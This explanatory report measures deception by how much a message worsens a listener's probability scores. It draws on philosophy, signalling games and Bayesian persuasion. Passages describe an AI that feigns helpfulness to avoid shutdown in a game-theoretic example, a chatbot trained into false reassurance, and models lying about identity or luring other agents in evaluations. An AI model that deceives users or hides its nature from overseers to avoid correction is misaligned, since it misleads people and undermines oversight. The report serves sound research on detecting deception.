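# Scoring deception by the harm it does to a listener's beliefs

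## What does it mean to score deception by its effect on beliefs?

To deceive people is, roughly, to give them a wrong idea of how things are. Researchers measuring deception in people or chatbots have mostly counted the deceiver's false statements. A belief-based measure instead compares the probability the listener gave to the truth before and after the message. A scoring rule, a tool first used in weather forecasting, turns each probability into a penalty. If the penalty is higher after the message, the message has made the listener's beliefs worse, whether or not anything in it was false.

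*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a house seller, Sam, and a buyer, Luca, who must decide whether to sign up for a showing. Suppose the basement of Sam's house floods every January. Sam truthfully tells Luca that an inspector found the basement dry in August, that the roof is new and that the neighbours are quiet, but never mentions the January flooding. Luca leaves with a higher opinion of the basement than he had that morning.

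The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. Sam did not lie by this definition, because Sam believed every word. In an example from the same entry, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with him the night before. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) say a full lie combines an intent to deceive, literally false words and a listener who ends up with a false impression. A palter has the intent and the effect without the false words. They conjecture that palters do more damage in total than lies, because a palter is harder to prove, easier to deny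 and easier on the conscience. They did not measure the damage, but their reasoning is sensible enough.

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel distinguishes lying, deception and damage in a way that suits measurement better. Lying depends on content, so detecting it requires only the accepted meaning of the words and what the speaker believes. Deception depends on the listener's beliefs, so detecting it requires some idea of how the listener interprets the message. Damage depends on the listener's decisions. One can occur without another. A glowing letter of recommendation may be a lie that deceives nobody, since everyone who reads such letters discounts them. Sam's remark about August is misleading but not a lie. And if Luca plans to pull the house down and build on the plot, Sam has misled him without damaging him, because Luca would do the same thing either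 way.

The harm score, defined below, measures harm to the listener's beliefs. Whether the listener then makes a worse decision is a related but separate question.

### A belief as a number

Luca comes away thinking it more likely than before that the basement stays dry, though he isn't certain. So a belief here means a probability for each possible state of the world, and the two states in this case are that the basement floods and that it doesn't. Suppose Luca starts with a 40% probability of flooding, and that 40% of the houses on the market there do flood.

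How far should the August remark move him? That depends on how sellers choose what to tell buyers, which is their disclosure policy. Suppose sellers with dry basements always cite the August inspection. Sellers whose basements flood cite it half the time and own up the other half. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief as the probability of hearing this remark from a house that floods, divided by the probability of hearing it at all:

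P(floods | remark) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

Out of 100 houses, 40 have basements that flood and 60 stay dry. Twenty of the 40 owners whose basements flood make the remark, and so do all 60 of the others. So 20 of the 80 remarks, or one in four, are about a house that floods.

Luca's estimate of the flood risk therefore drops from 40% to 25%. He has made no mistake, but his estimate for Sam's house is now further from the truth than when he arrived. If he bids on any house whose flood risk he puts below a third, the remark also harms him by leading him to bid when he otherwise wouldn't have. This calculation uses the sellers' actual policy, but a real listener can only guess at that policy and, as Abdulhai and colleagues point out, may guess wrong.

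### Penalties for being wrong

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and what turned out to be true, and returns a penalty. Lower is better, as in golf. (Some of the literature runs the other way: in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the forecaster tries to get a high score.)

This report mostly uses two scoring rules. The Brier loss is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of flooding and y is 1 if the basement floods and 0 if it doesn't. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the person gave to the true state. Luca now says 25%. Sam's basement floods, so Luca's Brier loss is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 and his log loss is −ln 0.25, about 1.39. If the basement had stayed dry, the same forecast would have given him a Brier loss of 0.0625 and a log loss of about 0.29.

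Why square the distance or take its logarithm, when one could just use the distance? Because of a property called propriety. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and to McCarthy (better known for designing the Lisp programming language), who stated the condition clearly in 1956. Write S(p, q) for the penalty that someone with belief q expects if they state p. The rule is proper if

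S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. In other words, you expect to do best by stating the probability you hold. Luca believes 25%. If he says so, he expects a Brier loss of 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875. If he says 10% to sound more confident, he expects 0.21.

The plain distance |p − y| fails this test. Luca expects a penalty of 0.375 if he says 25% but only 0.25 if he says 0%, so he does better by hiding his doubts. The problem is worse when measuring deception, because a seller who talked buyers out of a well-founded 25% and into a groundless 0% would, on average, seem to have improved their beliefs.

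Proper scoring rules also connect beliefs to decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes work by Ben Levinstein, building on Mark Schervish, that judges a belief by how well the action it leads to turns out, averaged over the decisions a person might face. Such averages behave as proper scoring rules. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, likewise interprets a proper score as the payoff of a rational decision-maker who relies on the forecast. A worse score therefore means worse decisions on average across some range of problems, though not necessarily in the one problem the listener faces, as the example of Luca and his bulldozer shows.

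### Being calibrated and knowing something

A person is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that if someone has the same attitude to all yellow toadstools, their confidence that a yellow toadstool is bad should match the share that are.

A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be useless. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) give an example in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, adapted here to houses. Half the houses stand on a low street where 90% of basements flood, and half on a hill where 10% do. Somebody who says "50%" of every house is perfectly calibrated, since half of all the houses flood, but is no use to a buyer. Their expected Brier loss is 0.25, against 0.09 for someone who knows where each house stands and says 90% or 10% accordingly. The gap of 0.16 comes from not knowing the location, and a calibration check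 alone would not reveal it.

Expected loss under a proper scoring rule splits into these two components. Let b be the belief the listener states, and let c be the actual frequency of flooding among all the cases in which the listener states b. For the Brier loss,

E[(b − y)²] = E[(b − c)²] + E[c(1 − c)]

The term with b − c is the calibration part, which measures how far the listener's probabilities lie from the frequencies behind them. The term with c(1 − c) is the informativeness part, the loss that remains even when the listener's probabilities are right. It is small when the listener can learn a lot from the messages. The log loss splits the same way, with Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) in place of the squared gap and entropy in place of c(1 − c). *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the two parts calibration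 loss and refinement loss, and credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that proper scoring rules in general consist of them. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) gives a three-way version that separates out the uncertainty of the base rate, and its proof requires only that the rule be strictly proper.

Nora, a more trusting buyer, hears the same sellers as Luca, but when a seller mentions the August inspection, she lowers her probability of flooding to 10%. Of every 100 sellers, 80 mention it, and a quarter of their houses flood. Her calibration part is 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.25)² = 0.018, and her informativeness part is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.15. The other 20 sellers admit the flooding, and she believes them, so she loses nothing there. Her total expected loss is 0.168, while Luca's is 0.15, all of it informativeness. Nora could eliminate her 0.018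 by learning to read sellers better, but neither buyer can reduce the 0.15 unless the sellers become more forthcoming or other evidence turns up.

### The harm score

With a loss function L and a true state s, the harm of a single message m is the loss after it minus the loss before it:

harm(m, s) = L(belief after m, s) − L(belief before m, s)

Positive values mean harm. In the example of Sam's house, the score is 0.5625 − 0.36 = +0.2025 with the Brier version and 1.39 − 0.92 ≈ +0.47 with log loss. The baseline here is the listener's belief before the message, but other baselines are possible. Sobel, for instance, compares the listener's belief with the belief a different message would have produced.

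To judge a seller's habits and not just one remark, take the average over everything the seller might say in every state, each case weighted by how often it comes up:

average harm = Σ P(s) × P(m | s) × harm(m, s), summed over all states s and messages m

P(m | s) is the disclosure policy, the chance that the seller sends message m in state s. For Luca and the sellers he deals with, the Brier sums look like this:

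| House | Seller's message | Share of cases | Loss before | Loss after | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | August inspection | 60% | 0.16 | 0.0625 | −0.0975 |
| Floods | August inspection | 20% | 0.36 | 0.5625 | +0.2025 |
| Floods | Owns up | 20% | 0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |

The weighted average is −0.09, so the policy behind Sam's remark improves the beliefs of buyers like Luca on average, even though the remark harmed Luca's own beliefs. Both are true because the average also includes the dry houses, where the same words move a buyer's beliefs the right way, and the sellers who admit the problem. Sobel finds the same thing in his games. A rational listener is not deceived "on average", but in some states the speaker's message leads that listener to a worse decision.

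A remark can also help the listener in one case while the policy behind it harms her on average. Suppose no seller ever admits that a house floods, and every seller cites the August inspection. The remark then carries no information, and a buyer who knows this stays at 40%. Nora, who doesn't know it, still drops to 10%. If the house is dry, the remark has helped her (0.01 − 0.16 = −0.15). If it floods, the remark has harmed her by more (0.81 − 0.36 = +0.45). The average is 0.6 × (−0.15) + 0.4 × 0.45 = +0.09, so the policy is harmful even though everything the sellers say is true.

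Anyone who reports a harm score should therefore state which of the two it is. A positive score for one message is weak evidence that the speaker was deceptive. An honest neighbour who happened to look into the basement in August, found it dry and told Luca so could get the same +0.2025 as Sam.

The closest published measure to this in work on language models is "belief misalignment", from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). It is the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth after a conversation, minus the distance before it, divided by the number of things the speaker said. The distance is not squared. The 2024 paper by Abdulhai and colleagues uses regret instead, meaning what the listener loses compared with acting on their prior beliefs.

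Other tests score the speaker's words instead of the listener's beliefs. In 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues ran a falsehood count alongside their own measure, using a language model to judge whether each utterance gave false information. *ASSERT* (2026), a set of methods for auditing generative AI, has a subtler rubric for "material conversational misrepresentation", which an auditor applies to the transcript and a file of reference facts. Under that rubric, a later correction does not undo an earlier misrepresentation. A harm score taken at the end of the conversation would not penalize the speaker for the misrepresentation if the listener believed the correction. One advantage of the rubric is that the auditor never has to find out what anybody believed.

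A count of false statements doesn't measure how Sam changes Luca's beliefs. If Sam talks about the roof and never mentions the basement, the count is zero, but the harm score is positive if Luca takes the silence as good news. If Luca infers nothing from the silence, his belief doesn't change and the harm score is also zero. The August remark is true but misleading, so it has a count of zero and a harm score of +0.2025. Falsehoods can also make beliefs more accurate. Schauer and Zeckhauser mention parents who do this by overstating the dangers of smoking to children who would otherwise underestimate them. Similarly, Sam might tell Luca that the basement floods every month. This is false, because it floods only in January, but if it raises Luca's belief that the basement floods at all from 40% to 90%, his Brier loss falls from 0.36 to 0.01. The falsehood count rises by one, while the harm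 score is −0.35.

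## Can a message be deceptive if nobody meant to mislead?

Sam and the honest neighbour get the same harm score for the same remark about August, though only Sam knows about the flooding in January. Most people would call only Sam a deceiver. This fits the traditional analysis in philosophy, which defines deceiving people as intentionally causing them to have a false belief. A common version adds that the deceiver must know or believe that it is false.

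Fallis and Lewis (2019) argue in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that it is too narrow to define deception as intentionally causing a false belief. A big bet in poker may not convince your opponent that you hold a strong hand, but it can raise enough doubt to make him fold. He has then been misled without believing anything outright. Many animals also mislead each other without having intentions about anybody's beliefs. Some fireflies, for example, lure males of another species by copying the flashes of its females.

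### Benefit in place of intention

Researchers who study animal signals therefore needed another way to tell deception from accident, and most of them settled on whether the message benefits the speaker, which can be any animal that signals, such as a firefly. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave the best-known formal version in 2010. He calls a message deceptive if it moves the listener's probabilities in the wrong direction, if speakers send it systematically, and if sending it benefits them and harms the listener.

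Fallis and Lewis keep the general idea but make two changes. They drop the requirement that the listener lose out, because people often deceive listeners for the listeners' own good, and because the listener's loss doesn't explain why anyone sends the message. They also replace Skyrms's test for a wrong movement in the listener's probabilities with a measure of accuracy. Under their definition, a message is deceptive if it makes those probabilities less accurate and the speaker gains from that. The first condition amounts to a positive harm score, so their definition differs from the harm score only by also requiring the speaker to gain.

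That condition is there to rule out accidents. If speakers gain from misleading, then natural selection or learning (or greed) will keep the misleading message in circulation, and it is no fluke that listeners end up misled. But gain compared with what? Skyrms compares the speaker's payoff with what the speaker would have got from a listener who knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis built a game to show that this is the wrong comparison. Here it is with house sellers in place of their imaginary animals, and with the seller's payoff first in each pair:

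| | Buyer buys outright | Buyer walks away | Buyer buys with flood insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Floods | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Half the houses flood. Owners of dry houses say "it's dry" three-quarters of the time and otherwise talk about the roof. Owners of houses that flood say "it's dry" three-eighths of the time, admit the flooding three-eighths of the time, and otherwise talk about the roof. A buyer who knows these habits and hears "it's dry" lowers his estimate of the probability of flooding from 1/2 to 1/3. He then buys outright, because his average payoff is 6.7, compared with 6 if he buys with insurance. If the house floods, the message has misled him, with a Brier harm of about +0.19. The seller gets 4, whereas she would have got nothing from a fully informed buyer, who would not have bought the house, so all of Skyrms's conditions are met.

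Yet the seller could have got 12 by talking about the roof, which would not have changed the buyer's probabilities. Owners of houses that flood average 4.5 across everything they say, so the lie gets them less than their average. If sellers gradually shift towards messages that get them more, they will tell the lie less and less. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the lie may be a blunder, and that a gain only counts if it helps explain why speakers send the message. They admit there are several ways to gain, and they leave the exact condition open.

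The objection is stronger for animals than for house sellers. A seller who says "it's dry" about a wet basement is lying, even if the lie doesn't benefit them. An animal's signal gets its meaning only from how animals use it, so there is less besides the sender's benefit to help us judge whether the signal is deceptive.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, would drop benefit from the definition. They call something deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, or to keep someone from getting information, and it succeeds. By function they mean the effect that explains why the thing exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A function can come from natural selection or from a person's intention, so the account covers both fireflies and politicians. It also excludes honest mistakes. A capuchin monkey that mistakes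 a shadow for a predator and gives the alarm misinforms the troop, but it has not deceived anyone, because alarm calls exist because they are accurate often enough.

Artiga and Paternotte leave benefit out of their definition of deception because deception can be generous. They imagine an animal that spots a hard-to-see predator and warns the others with the call for a different one. The others flee in a way that is not ideal but still better than staying put, while the caller is harmed because it draws the predator's attention. Artiga and Paternotte found no case like this in nature, and they accept that benefit is a good clue to deception for biologists in the field.

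Training could play the role of natural selection for a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot habitually reassures people, and training strengthened the habit because falsely reassured people gave it higher ratings. The habit's function would then be to misinform, whether or not the chatbot intends anything. But establishing this would require knowing the habit's history as well as its effects.

Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, raises a different problem for theories based on benefit. He uses a game from Skyrms, which Fallis and Lewis present as a story about mating. A female is terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, with equal probability, and a male must choose between dry land, the water and the beach. If she is terrestrial, he gets 10 on land and 8 on the beach, while she gets 2 on land and 10 on the beach. If she is amphibious, he gets 10 in the water and 8 on the beach, while she gets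 2 in the water and 10 on the beach. If she is aquatic, both get 10 in the water and nothing elsewhere.

Males would like to know whether a female is terrestrial or amphibious, and females would like to obscure this. Martínez takes the exact midpoint between the females' best outcome and the males' best outcome. The females then average 7.33, halfway between 4.67 and 10, and the males average 9.33, halfway between 8.67 and 10. For example, this result occurs if terrestrial females signal "beach" 70% of the time and "land" otherwise, amphibious females signal "water" 70% of the time and "beach" otherwise, and aquatic females always signal "water".

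When an amphibious female signals "beach", the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 33% to 30%, while his probability that she is terrestrial rises to 70%. The harm to his beliefs is about +0.31 in Brier loss, summed over all three states, and +0.11 in log loss. She gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would have got from a fully informed male. Skyrms would therefore have to call the signal deceptive, even though it's hard to think of a fairer arrangement. Martínez points out that the accuracy test of Fallis and Lewis also classes it as misleading.

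Martínez thinks it is a mistake to judge signals one at a time, because they are parts of a code that both parties maintain. The harm score partly supports him, since the whole policy lowers the male's expected Brier loss by about 0.25. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, a reply posted online, accepts the mathematics but still distinguishes maps drawn to reflect the territory from maps drawn to control what other people do. That seems right, but the difference is one of purpose, which the appeal to benefit was supposed to replace.

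### Intention without reading minds

The usual objection to defining deception by intention is that nobody knows how to find an intention inside a language model. With the best intention-based definitions, researchers can look for intention in the model's behaviour instead.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli first analyzed deception without reference to intention, in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022). In their main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and only the AI knows which. It decides whether to help, and a human then decides whether to shut it down. The AI cares ten times as much about staying on as about whether it helps, so in equilibrium both kinds of AI help and the human leaves both running. Ward and colleagues say the AI has an incentive to deceive because, if the human could see which kind it was, he would act differently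 and the AI would have no reason to try to influence him.

The human in this game starts at 50% and stays there because both kinds of AI behave alike, so the harm score measured from his earlier belief is zero.

Ward and others later restored belief and intention to the definition of deception, using structural causal games. These are diagrams of who can affect and observe what, and they let one ask how the players would have behaved if something had been different. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) restates the resulting definition. A speaker deceives a listener about a claim if the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener falsely believes the claim, and the speaker does not believe it. The speaker intended an outcome if they would have been just as content to behave in some other way had that outcome been going to happen anyway.

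Sam mentions the August inspection to get a bid. If Luca were certain to bid regardless of what he heard, Sam would have no reason to mention it. We can test for this motive in a chatbot, though not in Sam, by telling it that the sale has already gone through and seeing whether it still says the same thing. The neighbour doesn't meet the belief condition, because he thinks the basement is dry.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, goes further and requires deceptive behaviour to have particular causes inside the machine. The system must take the claim to be false, want the listener to believe it, and take its own behaviour to be a way of achieving this, and these states must produce the behaviour in their normal way. Berger uses "want" and "take" loosely, to cover any state that steers behaviour in the right way, and allows even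 a thermostat a very limited version. Berger objects that purely behavioural definitions include simple, less dangerous cases and give little guidance to researchers who look for deception inside a model. The second objection is a good one, but the text is an extended abstract and mostly outlines its arguments.

### Definitions that ignore intent

Auditors often have only a transcript, which alone does not reveal intent. For this reason, Fogliato and colleagues decided in *ASSERT* not to limit deception to deliberate falsehoods. They look instead for commitments that conflict with the reference facts, or go beyond them, in a way that could matter to the user.

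Leaving out intent doesn't make the verdicts objective. Fogliato and colleagues gave the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5 to several AI judges. The pass rate ranged from 80% with Opus 4.7 as the judge to 95% with Grok 4.3. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave almost the same pass rate but disagreed about 26 conversations.

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adapts its definition from animal signalling. A signal is deceptive if the listener's response benefits or could benefit the speaker, the response is reasonable given what the listener now believes, and that belief does not match the speaker's. The survey presents this as a way to avoid assuming intentions. It does so, but it still requires the speaker to have beliefs, which are nearly as hard to identify in a language model as intentions.

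### A mistake, a simplification and a failed lie

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a chatbot that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The chatbot may simply lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have seen the poor evidence but learned in training that agreeing with people earns approval. Or the false belief may serve a goal the chatbot has, such as keeping the user engaged. The chatbot's words are the same in each case, and Shi and colleagues count all three as deception, provided such outputs systematically mislead people. They treat the cause as a separate question.

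That is a sensible choice for measuring the damage to the user's beliefs, because the user is equally wrong about the supplement in all three cases. It is less sensible for repairing the chatbot, as Shi and colleagues recognise. Better training signals and calibration should help with ignorance, but a goal that rewards misleading people needs to be changed or constrained.

Chen and colleagues also define deception without requiring intention, but they draw the line elsewhere. They count an invented citation that happens to please a user as only an error. It becomes deception if the chatbot invents citations more often when it gains more from them, if it keeps doing so in similar situations, and if the inventions measurably change what users believe and do. Researchers can test all three conditions by experiment. The definition is also close to Fallis and Lewis's idea that the benefit should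 explain the message.

Suppose a teacher tells a class that water boils at 100°C. A pupil's probability that this holds at sea level goes from 50% to 95%, and her probability that it holds in La Paz, high in the Andes, goes from 50% to 90%. Her Brier loss falls by about 0.25 on the first question and rises by 0.56 on the second. Whether the teacher has done harm overall depends on how the two questions are weighted, which the harm score does not specify. With equal weights, the teacher has done harm. If the sea-level question matters ten times as much, the weighted average change in loss is about −0.17, so the teacher has helped.

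A definition based on intention handles this case better. The teacher wants the pupil to be right about kettles, and the error about La Paz is an unwanted side effect, whereas a man who says the same thing to win a bet in La Paz wants his listener to make that error. The survey's definition has more trouble with the teacher. If the teacher's aim is for pupils to pass an exam, the pupil's sensible response serves that aim and her belief differs from the teacher's, so a literal reading makes the teacher a deceiver. The *ASSERT* rubric avoids this result because someone added a reasonable exemption for teaching material that the speaker clearly marks as such.

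A harm score can also miss an attempt to deceive. Suppose Sam tells Luca that the basement has never flooded, and Luca doesn't believe him. Luca's probability stays at 40%, so the harm score is zero. If the claim makes him suspicious enough to go up to 60%, the score is −0.20, which counts Sam's lie as an improvement to Luca's beliefs. The traditional analysis doesn't call this deception either, since nobody was deceived, but it can readily classify it as attempted deception. Artiga and Paternotte likewise say that a failed attempt has the function of misinforming but doesn't fulfil it. The *ASSERT* rubric would mark Sam's claim as a violation whether or not Luca believed it.

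*Four Bridges* (2026), which measures deception in a game played by several AI agents, classified runs both by what an agent wrote and by what the others received. The two classifications differed in 13 of 392 runs. In ten of those, five each for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, the agent had written a message assigning another agent to the "death room", but a length limit cut off the assignment before anyone saw it. The agent had lured another if judged by what it wrote, but had only withheld information if judged by what arrived. The text these models wrote is surely the better guide to what they will do next time.

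### Harm by the speaker's own lights

One repair keeps the scoring rule but changes who supplies the truth. Instead of scoring Luca's beliefs against what the basement actually does, score them against the speaker's own probabilities. If q(s) is the probability the speaker gives to state s, then

speaker-relative harm = Σ q(s) × [L(belief after, s) − L(belief before, s)], summed over all states s

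This is the harm the speaker should expect the change in Luca's beliefs to do. With the Brier loss and two states it becomes simpler. Write q for the speaker's probability of flooding. The speaker's own uncertainty, q(1 − q), enters the loss both before and after the message and cancels, which leaves

(belief after − q)² − (belief before − q)²

So the score is positive when the message moves the listener further from what the speaker believes. Here are three people who make the August remark about a house that floods:

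| Speaker | Speaker's probability of flooding | Harm judged by the truth | Harm judged by the speaker's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 5% | +0.2025 | −0.0825 |
| Seller with doubts | 50% | +0.2025 | +0.0525 |
| Sam | 100% | +0.2025 | +0.2025 |

The neighbour thought he was helping, so his honest error scores zero under the new score if only positive values count as harm. Sam's score doesn't change, because he knew the truth. The score is positive when a speaker puts the risk of flooding above 32.5%, halfway between Luca's old and new beliefs, because the speaker is then moving Luca away from what they themselves believe. With log loss, the threshold is about 32%.

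The survey by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion when it compares the listener's belief with the speaker's. But it uses only the listener's belief after the message. Nora might have disagreed with Sam before he spoke, and a before-and-after score doesn't count that disagreement against him.

The repair allows for a speaker's mistakes about the basement but not for mistakes about how Luca will react. Suppose an honest neighbour puts the risk at 30% and says the basement looked dry to him, and Luca overreacts and drops to 10%. The neighbour now scores +0.03, though he never meant to reassure Luca that much. The failed lie still scores zero. Using the belief the speaker expected Luca to form could fix both problems. If Sam expected his "never flooded" to bring Luca down to 10%, the attempt scores +0.45 even though it failed. That is close to a numerical version of intention, and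 it requires finding out what Sam thinks about Luca as well as about the basement. Neither version counts against a seller who takes care never to visit the basement in January.

For an AI system, all of this depends on knowing what the model believes, which may be possible. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), researchers showed models their earlier answers in a fresh context, without the instructions that had produced them, and asked how likely the answers were to be true. Two models, Qwen and GLM, gave answers flagged as deceptive probabilities of 0.16 to 0.56, against 0.77 to 0.81 for the others. If a chatbot had told Luca that the basement stays dry, its speaker-relative score would be about +0.03 to +0.15 if its belief in that answer lay in the lower range, and slightly negative if it lay in the higher range. In this example, then, the sign of the score would separate the two groups.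 These probabilities are still self-reports, however, and a model that misleads Luca might also misreport its beliefs to a researcher.

A model's beliefs can also change with the prompt. Many tests establish what a model believes in one setting and assume it believes the same in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes an attempt to make Google's Gemini lie about its identity by having it play Qwen, a different model. The researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the role, and suspected that the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. Suppose its claim to be Qwen raises a listener's confidence that it is Qwen from 50% to 90%. The speaker-relative score is +0.56 if Gemini still believes it is Gemini, and −0.24 if it has come to believe it is Qwen. The harm measured against the truth is +0.56 in both cases.

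## Can a listener who updates correctly be deceived?

Nora's beliefs could get worse because she misread what the sellers told her. Luca knew the sellers' habits, and their remarks improved his beliefs on average, even though half the sellers with wet basements were hiding the problem. But those sellers made little effort to deceive him. Suppose somebody designed a disclosure policy purely to get Luca to do what they wanted, and he knew exactly what the policy was. Could it make his beliefs worse on average?

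By this measure, a listener who updates correctly can't be deceived, and the proof takes only a few lines. But a speaker can still change the listener's decisions to a surprising extent while improving the listener's beliefs. The standard example comes from a courtroom.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a speaker and a listener who start with the same probabilities. The speaker picks a disclosure policy before anyone knows the state and then has to stick to it. Economists call this requirement "commitment". It means the speaker can choose what to find out but can't then lie about the result or hide it. The listener sees the policy, receives a message, updates by Bayes' rule and acts.

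In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is more likely than innocence. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she also convicts when the two are equally likely. Both the prosecutor and the judge know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without further evidence, the judge acquits everybody. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%.

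The prosecutor can do better than that without faking anything. He chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses, but he must by law report every result. The investigation that wins him the most convictions always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. Half of the 60 incriminating reports are therefore about guilty people, so the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 for each and convicts all 60. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win as many convictions as he could.

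He can't raise the conviction rate to 70% because the judge's belief in guilt after the report must, on average, equal her belief before it. If she expected the report to raise her belief on average, she should already have raised it. Here, 60% of reports leave her belief at 0.5 and 40% leave it at 0, which averages to her starting belief of 0.3. She convicts only if her belief is at least 0.5, so at most 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%, of reports can lead to a conviction.

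Kamenica and Gentzkow call beliefs that average out in this way "Bayes plausible", and they show that Bayes' rule imposes no other limit. The prosecutor can therefore start from the beliefs he would like the judge to have, check that they average to 0.3, and work backwards to the investigation that produces them:

P(m | s) = P(s | m) × P(m) / P(s)

For an incriminating report about an innocent defendant, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

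The investigation gets the prosecutor as many convictions as possible. When the judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, because any guilty person she acquitted would be a conviction lost. When she convicts, the evidence is only just strong enough to persuade her, because if it were stronger, the investigation could have implicated a few more innocent people and she would still have convicted.

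### What the investigation does to her beliefs

| Defendant | Report | Share of cases | Brier loss before | Brier loss after | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | Incriminating | 30% | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.24 |
| Innocent | Incriminating | 30% | 0.09 | 0.25 | +0.16 |
| Innocent | Clears them | 40% | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |

The judge's expected Brier loss falls from 0.21 to 0.15, so the average harm is −0.06. Her expected log loss also falls, from 0.61 to 0.42. She knows more than she did, because she can now identify 40 people who are certainly innocent.

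Her verdicts are no more accurate, though. When she acquitted all 100 defendants, she was right about the 70 innocent ones. Now she is right about 30 guilty people and 40 innocent people, also 70 in total. The prosecutor has exchanged 30 wrongful acquittals for 30 wrongful convictions. This judge doesn't mind the exchange, but most real judges would, and they could limit it by requiring more certainty. If she convicted only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could get at most 0.3 / 0.9, or a third, of the defendants convicted.

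For each of the 30 innocent people with an incriminating report, the judge's Brier loss has risen from 0.09 to 0.25. Her belief about that person is worse than before, as a result of an investigation that someone designed to have this effect.

### Why no policy does worse than silence

The −0.06 in the courtroom example is not a coincidence. Let p be the listener's belief before the message and q(m) the belief after message m. As before, S(a, b) is the penalty that someone with belief b expects if they state a.

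Take all the cases in which the speaker sends m. If the listener has the right prior (the belief before the message), knows the policy and applies Bayes' rule, then q(m) matches how often each state actually occurs among those cases. Her average loss in them is therefore S(q(m), q(m)). Had she ignored the message and kept her old belief, her average loss in the same cases would have been S(p, q(m)). Under a proper scoring rule, nobody expects to do better by stating a belief other than their own, so

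S(q(m), q(m)) ≤ S(p, q(m))

Now weight each message by how often the speaker sends it and add up:

Σ P(m) × S(q(m), q(m)) ≤ Σ P(m) × S(p, q(m)) = S(p, p)

The final equality holds because the sum before it is the average loss, over all cases, of someone whose belief stays at p. The left-hand side is the listener's expected loss with the messages, and the right-hand side is her expected loss without them. The average harm is the first minus the second, so it is never positive. If the rule is strictly proper, the average harm is zero only when no message changes her belief.

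The argument proves slightly more than the original claim, because the first inequality holds for each message separately. Even the incriminating report improves the judge's beliefs on average. Her average Brier loss for the 60 people who get one falls from 0.29 to 0.25.

With the Brier loss and two states, the average harm has a simple form:

average harm = −Σ P(m) × (q(m) − p)²

For the judge this is −(0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3²) = −0.06, and for Luca it is the −0.09 calculated earlier. So for such a listener, the score only measures how much the speaker moves her beliefs. A prosecutor who says nothing gets 0, the scheming prosecutor gets −0.06 and a completely open one gets −0.21. The scheming prosecutor scores better than the silent one because he moves the judge's beliefs more, and his motive doesn't affect the score.

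Philosophers usually credit the idea behind the proof to I. J. Good, who showed in 1967 that a person who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before making a decision. Economists usually cite David Blackwell's more general 1951 work on comparing sources of information. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Janina Hosiasson had already proved Good's result in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey knew it but never published it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, tries to get Hosiasson the credit. Graham Oddie gave the version for beliefs in 1997, using a strictly proper score in place of utility.

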